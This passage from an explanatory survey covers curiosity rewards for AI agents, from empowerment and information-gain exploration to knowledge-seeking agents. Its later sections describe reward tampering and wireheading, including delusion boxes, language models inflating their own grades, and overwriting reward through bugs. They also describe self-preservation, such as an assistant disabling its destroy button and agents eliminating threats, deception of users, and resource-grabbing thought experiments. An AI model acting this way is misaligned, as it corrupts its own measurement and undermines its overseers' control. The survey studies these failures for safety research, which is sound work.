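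|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user had no need to go there. The gap in the last row probably comes from how the assistants model the bystander. The goal-inferring assistant seems to treat the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander in place. The other assistant assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements. Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had done harm, but it significantly reduced the user's success.

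Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace mutual information with a measure of how many possible goals a person could attain. They weight each goal by the square of the person's chance of attaining it, so a goal the person would reach half the time counts a quarter as much as one they are certain to reach. An assistant maximizing ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Because this measure allows for human error, an assistant maximizing it offers fewer options when a long menu would lead people to choose badly, and sometimes asks for confirmation.

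To combine people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is each person's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0. If one has no power and the other has 10 bits, the score is slightly below 0, and no further gain for the stronger person can raise it to 0.

This objective does not reward the assistant for its own power, but that power can still be useful to the people it serves. In a simplified model with two buttons, Heitzig and Potham find that for most settings the assistant leaves its pause button working but disables its destroy button, because once destroyed it could never help again. They also expect that the assistant might mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help them cooperate, and that it might gain more power than it gives, for example by making discoveries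 that only it can understand.

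## Whether maximizing a curiosity reward yields the most informative experience

Prediction error, novelty, information gain and empowerment are stand-ins for how much an agent learns, so an agent could maximize such a reward and still learn less than it might have. To see when this happens, Viteri and colleagues set training aside and work out what an agent would do if it maximized each reward perfectly.

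### Comparing policies by the evidence they collect

Testing whether maximizing a curiosity reward yields the most informative experience requires a standard of exploration that doesn't depend on any of the rewards. Viteri and colleagues compare policies by their records, meaning everything the agent did and observed. One policy explores at least as well as another if its record can be converted into the record the other would have produced. The conversion may use random numbers, but it must work in every possible world, without being told which one the agent is in. The first policy may also take longer to collect its record.

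For example, you can round 21.4 degrees to 21, but you can't recover 21.4 from 21, so a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree gives a better record than one that shows only whole degrees. Tossing a fair coin alongside the cruder thermometer doesn't help, because someone with the precise reading can toss a coin too.

The error of a conversion is

error = max over worlds of ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

where P(z) is the probability that the conversion produces the record z, and Q(z) is the probability that the other policy would have produced it. A perfect conversion has an error of 0, and guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question has an error of 1/2. A policy dominates another if its record can reproduce the other's as accurately as anyone likes, given enough time, while the reverse is impossible.

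The standard rests on work from the 1950s and 1960s by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam. If someone choosing between options with payoffs from 0 to 1 uses a converted record with an error of 0.01 instead of the real one, their expected payoff falls by at most 0.01, whatever the decision is about. However, the standard cannot rank every pair of policies. For example, a policy that only reads a thermometer and one that only reads a barometer may each collect information the other lacks.

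### The alarm machine

Viteri and colleagues' main example uses the alarm described earlier, which may go off once or stay silent forever. The alarm is part of a machine with a display. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, it does not get this answer, but the display stays on and shows a digit that the agent controls and a colour that changes at random. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it. It can observe the alarm in both modes.

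Inspecting dominates playing. Someone with an inspecting agent's record can simulate a playing agent's record by copying the alarm signals, working out which digits the playing agent would have chosen, and tossing a coin for the colours. The reverse conversion fails because, however long a playing agent has waited without hearing the alarm, it may still ring later or may never ring. The playing agent's record is the same in both cases, so any conversion is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

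The table shows the rewards an agent expects at the start if it believes that the alarm has a 1/2 probability of never ringing and that each delay is half as likely as the one before.

| Step | Surprisal if it inspects | Surprisal if it plays | Information if it inspects | Information if it plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| First display | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
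| First alarm check | 0.50 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Second display | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Second alarm check | 0.25 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.49 bits |

An agent that maximizes surprisal always plays, whatever its discount factor. At startup, both choices produce two unpredictable bits. Inspecting gives the answer about the alarm and a random colour, while playing gives two random bits, but surprisal rewards all these bits equally. From then on, the playing agent earns a bit from every new colour.

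An agent with a count-based bonus also plays if it adds up its reward over 64 steps or more. After inspecting, it would see the same blank observation almost every time, so its bonus would shrink. With a bonus of 1/√(n + 1) for an observation seen n times before, it could earn at most 202 in 10,000 steps if it inspected, but at least 278 if it played, because the colours vary what it sees.

Empowerment is 1 bit when the agent can set the digit and 0 when the display is off. An agent that maximizes empowerment over time therefore plays to keep control of a display it already understands.

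Other rewards fail in separate small examples:

- **Skill discovery.** One action reads an unknown bit, and the others lead to states that reveal nothing about the world. An agent with two equally likely skills reads the bit at most half the time. If both skills read it, they would end up in the same state, and an observer could no longer tell them apart.
- **Compression progress.** One button reveals a fixed fact about the world and another produces a random bit. Every later observation repeats the first. If nobody tells the compressor which button is informative, swapping the buttons' roles leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged. Some policy that always starts with the same button is therefore optimal in both arrangements, and in one of them that button is the useless one.

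### Where information gain succeeds and where it ties

An agent that maximizes information gain inspects the machine if it adds up its gains over a fixed number of steps or discounts later gains. After two alarm checks, an inspecting agent expects a total of 1.75 bits and a playing agent 1.30. But the playing agent catches up over time, and with no discount and no time limit, every policy has the same expected total of 2 bits, so all are optimal.

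The totals are equal because waiting removes the uncertainty on average. After ten silent checks, the probability that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 1,025, and it keeps falling. But the alarm could still ring after any given check, in which case a playing agent that has concluded "never" is wrong.

How serious this is depends on how much one trusts the agent's starting probabilities. An agent that trusts them will be nearly certain after a few dozen silent checks, and on average its record will do almost as well as an inspecting agent's. Viteri and colleagues still count this as a failure because they require the conversion to work in every possible world.

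The case against surprisal, counts and empowerment is stronger. If the machine hid the alarm signal, an agent that played would never learn anything about the alarm, but over a long run playing would still earn it more of these three rewards than not playing.

### Four bits at once or three in turn

Even without noise or a display to control, an agent can choose to learn less. In another example, the world contains four unknown bits, so 16 worlds are equally likely. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals only three of them, one per step.

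Viteri and colleagues compare four rewards for a change of belief. If q is the old probability of a world and p is the new one, the rewards are:

- information gain, Σ p log₂(p/q);
- squared change, Σ (p − q)², also called the Brier reward;
- absolute change, Σ |p − q|;
- Hellinger change, Σ (√p − √q)².

Absolute and Hellinger change come from a 2013 paper on knowledge-seeking agents by Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter.

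When the agent learns all four bits at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other 15 worlds each lose 1/16, which brings the total absolute change to 1.875. When the agent learns a single bit, it rules out half of the remaining worlds. The eliminated worlds lose a total probability of 1/2 and the others gain 1/2, so the absolute change is 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore gives a total reward of 3.

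The Hellinger change is 2 − 2√(1/16) = 1.5 when the agent learns four bits at once and 2 − 2√(1/2), or about 0.586, when it learns a single bit, so learning three bits one after another earns it about 1.76. The last column of the table shows what the agent would earn if it could learn the same four bits one at a time.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn | Four bits in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
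| Information gain | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Squared change | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Absolute change | 1.875 | 3 | 4 |
| Hellinger change | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.34 |

An agent that maximizes absolute or Hellinger change takes the three bits for any discount factor from 0.9 up to 1. It then has to guess the fourth bit forever.

The last column shows what goes wrong. Splitting the same news into pieces leaves the information gain and the squared change as they were, but increases the other two rewards. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, explain which measures avoid this. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to somebody facing some decision. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

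- No news has a negative value.
- News that changes no beliefs is worth nothing.
- The order in which news arrives does not affect the expected total.

A valid measure also gives the same expected total whether the news arrives all at once or in pieces. Information gain and squared change are valid, but absolute change is not, because it is a true distance between beliefs, and Frankel and Kamenica show that no true distance is valid. A detour is at least as long as the direct route, so an agent rewarded for the distance its beliefs move can gain by taking detours. Hellinger change in this squared form is not a true distance, but the table shows that it is also invalid. Frankel and Kamenica also prove that valid measures are the only rewards for information that never give someone a reason to delay revealing it.

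The agent that takes three bits has correct beliefs at every step, and each reward is for something it really learned. It doesn't watch static, forge data or forget anything. It still permanently gives up the fourth bit, because its reward measures how much its beliefs change along the way, while its designers cared about what it would know at the end. An agent with an epistemic drive can therefore exploit a gap between its reward and what its designers intended, even when it reasons perfectly.

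Absolute change and Hellinger change work well as rewards on the alarm machine, where agents that maximize either one inspect even without a discount. Success in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a reward will work in another.

### A guarantee for finitely many worlds

Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing its expected total information gain, with no discount or time limit, never chooses a dominated policy. They assume that there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and that the agent gives every world a nonzero probability. Under these assumptions, a policy that dominates another also has a higher expected total. The same holds for squared change, and for any other reward whose total is the expected rise in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

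The proof works because, with finitely many worlds, a small average error means a small error in every world. If there are 100 equally likely worlds and the average error is 0.0001, the error in any one of them is at most 0.01. The alarm machine has infinitely many possible worlds, with probabilities that shrink towards zero, so a large error in a very improbable world hardly affects the average.

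The theorem does not cover discounted rewards, and a discount can bring the problem back. Suppose an agent can learn one bit now, or wait ten steps and learn that bit together with another. Waiting dominates, because the standard allows extra time. But with a discount factor of 0.9, two bits ten steps later are worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 bits, so the agent takes the single bit. Discounting made the agent inspect on the alarm machine, but no single discount factor is right for both cases.

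Sometimes no policy can learn everything. Suppose the world contains two unknown bits, the agent's first action reads one of them, and every later observation is blank. If the agent reads the first bit with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. Reducing one error increases the other, so no policy dominates any other.

### A score that always rewards better exploration

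To cover infinitely many worlds as well, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from the conversion errors. They list a series of finite experiments that an agent could carry out from the start, chosen so that they approximate every possible one. The score is

J = 1 − Σ wⱼℓⱼ,

where ℓⱼ is the error that remains in reproducing experiment j after unlimited time, and the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A dominant policy always scores higher than the policy it dominates.

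The weights determine how policies compare when the standard does not. Suppose there are two unknown bits and the list contains only the two experiments that read them. With equal weights, every policy scores 0.75. With a weight of 3/4 on the first bit, the best policy always reads that bit. The designer has to choose the weights, just as the designer has to choose the data for a sealed audit.

No algorithm can calculate the score in general. A policy could run a program in the background and read an unknown bit only if the program finishes. This policy explores completely if the program finishes and learns nothing if it runs forever. An algorithm that could calculate every policy's score would therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The same argument rules out calculating total information gain with no discount or time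 limit. The problem comes from giving the agent unlimited time, so it need not arise when the number of steps is fixed.

Viteri and colleagues tested versions of the score with a fixed number of steps on 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds. One version selected the three-step policy with the lowest average error in reproducing all 128 possible three-step plans. They tested that policy by its largest error on any of 32,768 four-step plans. In 18 sets, this error was smaller than that of the policy that maximized squared change. It was equal in 2 sets and larger in 2.

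They also compared it with policies that minimized the largest three-step error instead of the average, while earning at least as much reward for squared change. It beat these in 6 sets, tied in 1 and lost in 15, although the median difference was only about 0.003. So the advantage over squared change depends partly on how the designer combines the errors.

These results are also weak evidence of a practical benefit because Viteri and colleagues designed the presentation and the controls after looking at the cases. An earlier test, with a standard for success fixed in advance, measured how well the agent could guess yes-or-no facts about ten sets of worlds. A version of the score tied with squared change in five sets and lost to it in the other five.

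### Agents that still have to learn

The alarm machine example shows how an agent would behave if it maximized a reward perfectly. Viteri and colleagues make no claims about training, during which an agent may never find that behaviour and may pick up useful evidence while looking for it.

The agent may not receive the reward the theory describes, because information gain usually has to be estimated. Elmoznino and colleagues show how hard this is for a sequence model in a changing environment. A reward that compares predictions made with and without an observation would match information gain in every environment only if the model skipped an unlimited number of steps and then predicted an unlimited number of later ones.

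In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that began with no knowledge of a maze, used their experience to estimate where each action led, and planned with those estimates. Across 135 classes of mazes, agents seeking information gain were best on average at discovering places and at building an accurate model of the maze. Agents seeking novelty spread their visits most evenly.

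Seeking surprise worked better in the mazes than the alarm machine would suggest. Agents that did so were also good at discovering places and modelling the maze, because untried actions were surprising too. They tended to settle in a room with random outcomes only after they had learned much of the rest of the maze. Passages in the basic mazes also ran both ways, so an agent could usually go back for something it had missed, whereas the choice on the alarm machine is permanent.

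Empowerment failed because Gruaz and colleagues' agents had to calculate it from their own estimates of how the world worked. The agents treated an untried action as equally likely to lead anywhere, so unfamiliar places seemed to offer little control, and they stayed where they had already been. Viteri and colleagues' analysis of perfect optimizers leaves this problem out because they calculate empowerment from the true workings of each world.

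The best reward also depended on the layout. In a maze shaped like a single long corridor, with many one-way routes back to one room, novelty was among the best rewards for discovering places. When a branching tree replaced the corridor, novelty was among the worst, because agents headed for new places and left side branches untried. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) likewise finds in grid-world experiments that random events, deadly hazards and the agent's changing world model all affect how well each exploration strategy works. In Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, an equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures in every class of maze.

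## Whether an agent can fake knowledge to itself

Viteri and colleagues analysed agents that could choose what to observe but could not tamper with their observations, as real agents often can. A robot can hold a photograph in front of its own camera, and if that earned it a curiosity reward, it would have little reason to look at anything else. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has argued that this trick does not work for an agent that wants knowledge, because the agent already knows what is in the photograph.

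### Agents that want only to know

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes an idealized agent with no teacher and no outside reward, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It considers every deterministic world that a computer program could simulate, and gives each one a prior probability. In a deterministic world the same actions always lead to the same observations, so each observation rules out every world that predicted something else. The agent's utility after a history h is

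u(h) = −ρ(h),

where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the worlds that are still consistent with h. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, which differ only in a hidden three-bit code. Each bit the agent reads halves ρ, so its utility rises from −1 to −1/2, −1/4 and finally −1/8.

Surprisal and information gain are equal in such worlds. When the agent makes an observation that had probability p(x), Bayes' rule divides the probability of every world that remains possible by p(x), which makes the KL divergence −log₂ p(x). An agent that seeks surprise therefore also gains information. Orseau proved that, for a range of planning horizons, such an agent's choices eventually become as good as those of an agent that knew the true world from the start.

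This stops working when the world contains chance, so Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, gave their agent a utility based on expected information gain. The agent considers every world that a program could simulate, including worlds with random events. Its prior favours simple worlds, halving a world's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

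Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, derives a form of the expected gain that shows why noise earns nothing:

EIG = Σ p(M) D(p(x | M) ‖ p(x)).

The expected information gain is the average distance between the prediction under each possible world and the agent's overall prediction. The trick coin always lands heads in one possible world and always lands tails in the other, while the agent's own prediction is 50–50. The prediction under each world is 1 bit away from the agent's, so the gain is 1 bit. If a screen shows static in every possible world, the prediction under each world is the same as the agent's, and the gain is zero.

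Orseau and colleagues show that the knowledge-seeking agent does not treat noise as information, and prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Reward-seeking agents have no such guarantee. AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes reward over all computable worlds, can decide that more exploration is not worthwhile and never find out what it missed. The knowledge-seeking agent may still never be certain which world it is in. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds will turn from green to blue after next Tuesday, which no earlier observation can rule out.

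They also prove that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explains that an agent whose goal is to predict its future could enter a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, and predict perfectly from then on. The knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to doing so, because it would have nothing left to learn. It can still fall into a trap that it does not recognise.

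"Hooked on Noise", a demonstration in the AIXIjs set of web browser simulations, compares these agents. A robot moves around a grid and observes only which of the four neighbouring squares are walls, so there are 16 possible observations. One square near a corner produces observations at random. If all 16 are equally likely, each step there has a surprisal of 4 bits, however long the robot stays. The agents that seek improbable observations stay at the noisy square and fail to explore the grid. The agent that seeks information gain ignores the square and explores normally.

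### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what four idealized agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends the box a program, and the box runs it on the world's real output and shows the agent the result. The agents have already explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

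A reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Its expected reward per step is at least P if it uses the box and at most Pr + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 if r is 1/2.

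A goal-seeking agent earns 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and every step of delay halves the value of that reward. Suppose reaching the goal in the real world would take ten steps, while the box can display the right observations in two. The agent uses the box once P exceeds 2² ÷ 2¹⁰, or 1/256. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns 1 for each correct prediction, programs the box to show something predictable, such as endless zeros.

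The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from a box programmed to show only zeros. In the example with the hidden code, all eight worlds predict those zeros, so the agent can't rule any of them out and its utility stays at −1. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently. Occasional use can be harmless, since a program that swaps 0s and 1s hides nothing from an agent that can swap them back. Their argument is informal and concerns an agent that already knows how its world works, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

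The 2011 agent resists forged data but not noise. Orseau concedes in the interview with Muehlhauser that it may stare at the static on a detuned television forever, and that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'". Only the 2013 agent resists both forged data and noise.

### Survival

Ring and Orseau next allow the world to read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. For comparison, they add a survival agent, which earns 1 for every step on which its original code is intact. This agent can become too cautious. If it believes that an action deletes its code for a step, it may never try that action again, even after the action becomes harmless.

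In a simplified case, an ideal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so it has nothing to gain from the world and loses reward only if something alters its code. The prediction-seeking agent behaves much the same way, but it has to blind itself to use the box, so it can't see threats coming. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before it uses the box, and could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

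The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because an altered agent might no longer choose informative actions. But survival is only an instrumental goal, and an intact agent gets no reward where it has nothing to learn. The agent therefore keeps exploring, though more cautiously than it would if nothing could alter its code.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their results support this only in the sense that the agent does what its utility function describes. They did not examine what it would do to anyone else in its world.

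### Why planted evidence should be worthless

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau claimed that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. Orseau was "not 100% sure", but thought that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

The claim depends on four premises:

1. The agent remembers everything it has done and seen.
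2. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the true world is among its hypotheses.
3. It immediately works out everything that follows from what it knows.
4. Its actions can change what it observes, but not its beliefs or the calculation of its reward.

Given these premises, every hypothesis assigns a planted observation a probability of 1. Bayes' rule multiplies and divides each prior probability by 1, so the agent's beliefs do not change and the information gain is zero. Altering a real observation does not help either, because the altered version cannot carry more information about the world, on average, than the original.

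The argument is valid, but no real agent satisfies all four premises.

### Agents that can forget

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, let the environment rewrite an agent's memory. The agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the actions it remembers. But if the environment repeatedly waits ten steps, erases the last five from memory, and changes the final observation that remains, the agent's remembered actions always look right, although after 1,000 steps it remembers only about 500.

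A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but even with one, an environment can deceive reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents any number of times, because their behaviour eventually becomes predictable and the environment can invent a past that fits that behaviour. Orseau and Ring argue that it can deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only a finite number of times, because nothing can consistently predict which experiment such an agent will try next. They note that this argument has a gap, because the environment might be able to systematically turn a real history into a false one without predicting anything.

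An agent might also erase its own memory to learn the same thing again. As with learning progress, this increases its total reward only if forgetting carries no penalty. If the reward is the drop in entropy, the agent loses 1 bit when it forgets what it learned about the trick coin, which cancels the bit it gains by relearning it. If the reward is the KL divergence after each toss, the agent gains 1 bit every time it relearns and loses nothing when it forgets, although the two rewards are equal on average for an ideal Bayesian agent.

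The 2011 agent has less reason to forget, because its utility depends on how much it will know at one distant step, not on how often it learns something along the way.

### Beliefs that never settle

An agent can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still collect false information if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose it is convinced that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Heads and tails keep cancelling out, so the agent returns to even odds infinitely often, and each time the next toss gives it a reward of about 0.03 bits of KL divergence. The agent can toss the coin itself and collect this reward forever. It would not plan to do so, since it expects the tosses to settle the question, but a learning algorithm that reinforces whatever was rewarded in the past could learn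 to do it. A reward for falling entropy could never add up to more than 1 bit here.

Systems built from neural networks depart further from the ideal. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), a method for exploration by robotic vehicles, uses the bonus

r = α D(q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h)),

where z is the world model's summary of the current situation, h is the history, o is the new observation and α sets the strength of curiosity. The distribution p is the model's guess before the observation, and q is its estimate afterwards. Both are learned approximations, so they can differ even when there is nothing to learn. If they are bell curves of equal width whose centres stay one standard deviation apart, the divergence is 0.72 bits at every step.

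An agent can plant evidence without "already knowing" what it will observe, because the policy that chooses its actions is usually separate from the world model that makes its predictions. Training can teach the policy to put a certain photograph in front of the camera while the world model, which determines the agent's reward, still fails to predict what the camera will see.

### Planting what the agent cannot work out

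An agent with limited computing power can plant data that it cannot predict. For example, it could program the delusion box to show the digits of π in order. An ideal agent would predict every digit, but an agent that cannot calculate the next one gives each possibility a probability of 1/10. If it counts the digits among the facts worth knowing, it earns 3.32 bits for each one. It learns true facts about π but nothing about the world outside the box. An agent rewarded for compression can exploit the same weakness with encrypted data.

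No computer can run the ideal agent exactly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that even a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy with a fixed planning horizon is only "limit computable". This means a program can keep revising its answer until the answer is right, but there is no general way to determine when that has happened.

Some of the programs in the ideal agent's prior may stop without producing another observation, so the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than 1. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two worlds and two actions, where only one action reveals which world is real. An agent that seeks surprise without correcting for the missing probability values the revealing action at about 0.43 and the useless one at 0.5, so it takes the useless one.

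### When the agent can reach its own mind

The delusion box changes what reaches the agent but leaves the agent's beliefs and utility function alone. A real agent, however, runs on hardware that is part of its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) criticises traditional models of rational action for treating the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) warns that an agent may take serious risks if it does not recognise that something could alter its memory or computer.

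An agent can sometimes reach its own code through ordinary actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. If the program that calculates an agent's information gain ran on the same machine as the game, the agent could use a similar bug to overwrite the result with a large number.

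Whether an agent would overwrite the number that measures its knowledge depends on how it chooses its actions. An agent that plans with its present utility function evaluates each plan by how much it would know afterward. It would predict that overwriting the number rules out no possible worlds, so it would have no reason to do it. An agent whose training reinforces whatever produces a high number could learn to overwrite it, as it could with any other reward signal.

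Another kind of tampering is harder to distinguish from normal curiosity. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "feedback tampering" for when an agent influences how its reward function is learned. A curiosity reward based on a learned world model always allows this, because the agent chooses the data that train the model. For example, an agent might avoid data that would improve its model's predictions of a rewarding place so much that the place stopped being rewarding. Every curious agent must choose what to observe, but this one is also protecting its source of reward.

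### Evidence from systems that score themselves

Two groups of experiments come close to testing this kind of self-deception, but neither tests it directly. Mittal and Gupta's experiments with learning progress produced badly inflated rewards when the agent influenced the test data. But Mittal and Gupta set up these failures deliberately, so the results show that such a reward can be exploited, not that agents tend to discover how on their own.

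In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) also let the exploit emerge during training, but they used a different reward. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing what the reward is for. Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality.

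When Llama's own grades determined its reward on the summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality stayed at about 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades did not affect the reward, and by about 0.92 when they did. They inflated their grades much less on the film reviews, by about 0.20, perhaps because right and wrong answers are clearer there. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept doing the task, getting about 75% of the answers right.

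They also prove that cheating is always the best policy if some action gives the maximum reward at any time and honest work always gives less. The theorem does not apply to an ideal knowledge-seeking agent, because a planted observation earns it nothing. It would apply if the agent were trained on a score that it could overwrite.

An information reward is harder to inflate than a grade, because the agent usually has to do it through its world model instead of writing down a number. How much harder is unknown. One could test this directly by rewarding an agent for information gain, giving it a way to damage or edit its own model, and seeing whether it learns to do so.

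### Whether only knowledge resists forgery

Agents with other goals can also avoid the delusion box. AI theorist Bill Hibbard replied to Ring and Orseau in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* by proposing that an agent calculate its utility from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. Suppose the can-collecting robot's goal is for its model to represent the bin as full. If the robot programs the box to show a full bin, its model accounts for the box and still represents the bin as empty, so the robot gains nothing, even though it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the box because they had defined its goal only in terms of observations.

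Hibbard's solution requires an accurate model, but he argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

Orseau was probably wrong to suspect that knowledge is unique in this respect. A knowledge-seeking agent resists forged observations because its utility depends on its beliefs about the world, and a designer can build other goals the same way. Knowledge is still easier to build in as a goal. The designer of Hibbard's robot has to find what represents cans and bins inside a model that may have learned its own concepts. Computing information gain requires only the agent's probabilities, whatever they are about, though the designer still has to choose which hypotheses count.

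The advantage depends on the agent not falsifying those probabilities, and an agent that plans with its present utility function has its own reason not to. It would want to protect its memory and code from accidents, attacks, and designers who wanted to make it less curious.

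## Whether purely intellectual goals lead to seeking resources

An agent that protects its memory and code so that it can keep learning is treating survival as an instrumental goal. An agent that wants only knowledge also has an instrumental reason to acquire computers and scientific instruments, because having more of them lets it test more hypotheses and make more observations.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument about goals in general in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. Its opening example is a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off and acquires resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers prevent this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they make success more likely for a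 wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. It does not care about matter or energy for their own sake, but more of both would let it build more computers and calculate more digits. Because π has infinitely many digits, its goal would never give it a reason to stop. It would also have a reason to eliminate anything that might interfere.

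Most agents want information as a means to other goals, so they have no reason to keep learning once the effort outweighs the benefit. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that values knowledge for its own sake lacks this limit, because it wants facts even when they aren't useful.

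### The machine that wanted a proof

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function that implies very precise estimates of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. In a thought experiment usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, a machine built to settle the hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which credits Minsky only tentatively, describes a version in which somebody asks an AI for a proof and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. It does this because more computing improves its chance of finding a proof, and its goal gives no value to whatever the computers replace, including people.

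In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language, and the communities certified it the next day. In his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and steered the search towards a similar situation for the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

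This refutes one assumption in the thought experiment, that the proof might take a planet's worth of computers. It also shows that asking a capable AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis need not cause a disaster. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which a staff member told Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy it.

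But neither attempt tests what an AI would do if finding a proof were its sole final goal, pursued without limit. In both, the task was bounded, and people chose the problem, supplied the computers, supervised the work and decided when to publish. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance.

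The proof is stronger evidence about AI's abilities than about its goals. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. If so, a system that sought unlimited knowledge would be better at getting resources, but the proof is not evidence that such a system exists.

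### Answering one question

Whether a thirst for knowledge ever ends depends on what exactly the agent wants to know. Suppose it wants only to learn whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and is 90% sure that it is. Its uncertainty has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so it can expect to gain at most 0.47 bits by settling the question. (An ideal Bayesian agent would already have worked out the answer, so this applies only to agents with limited computing power.)

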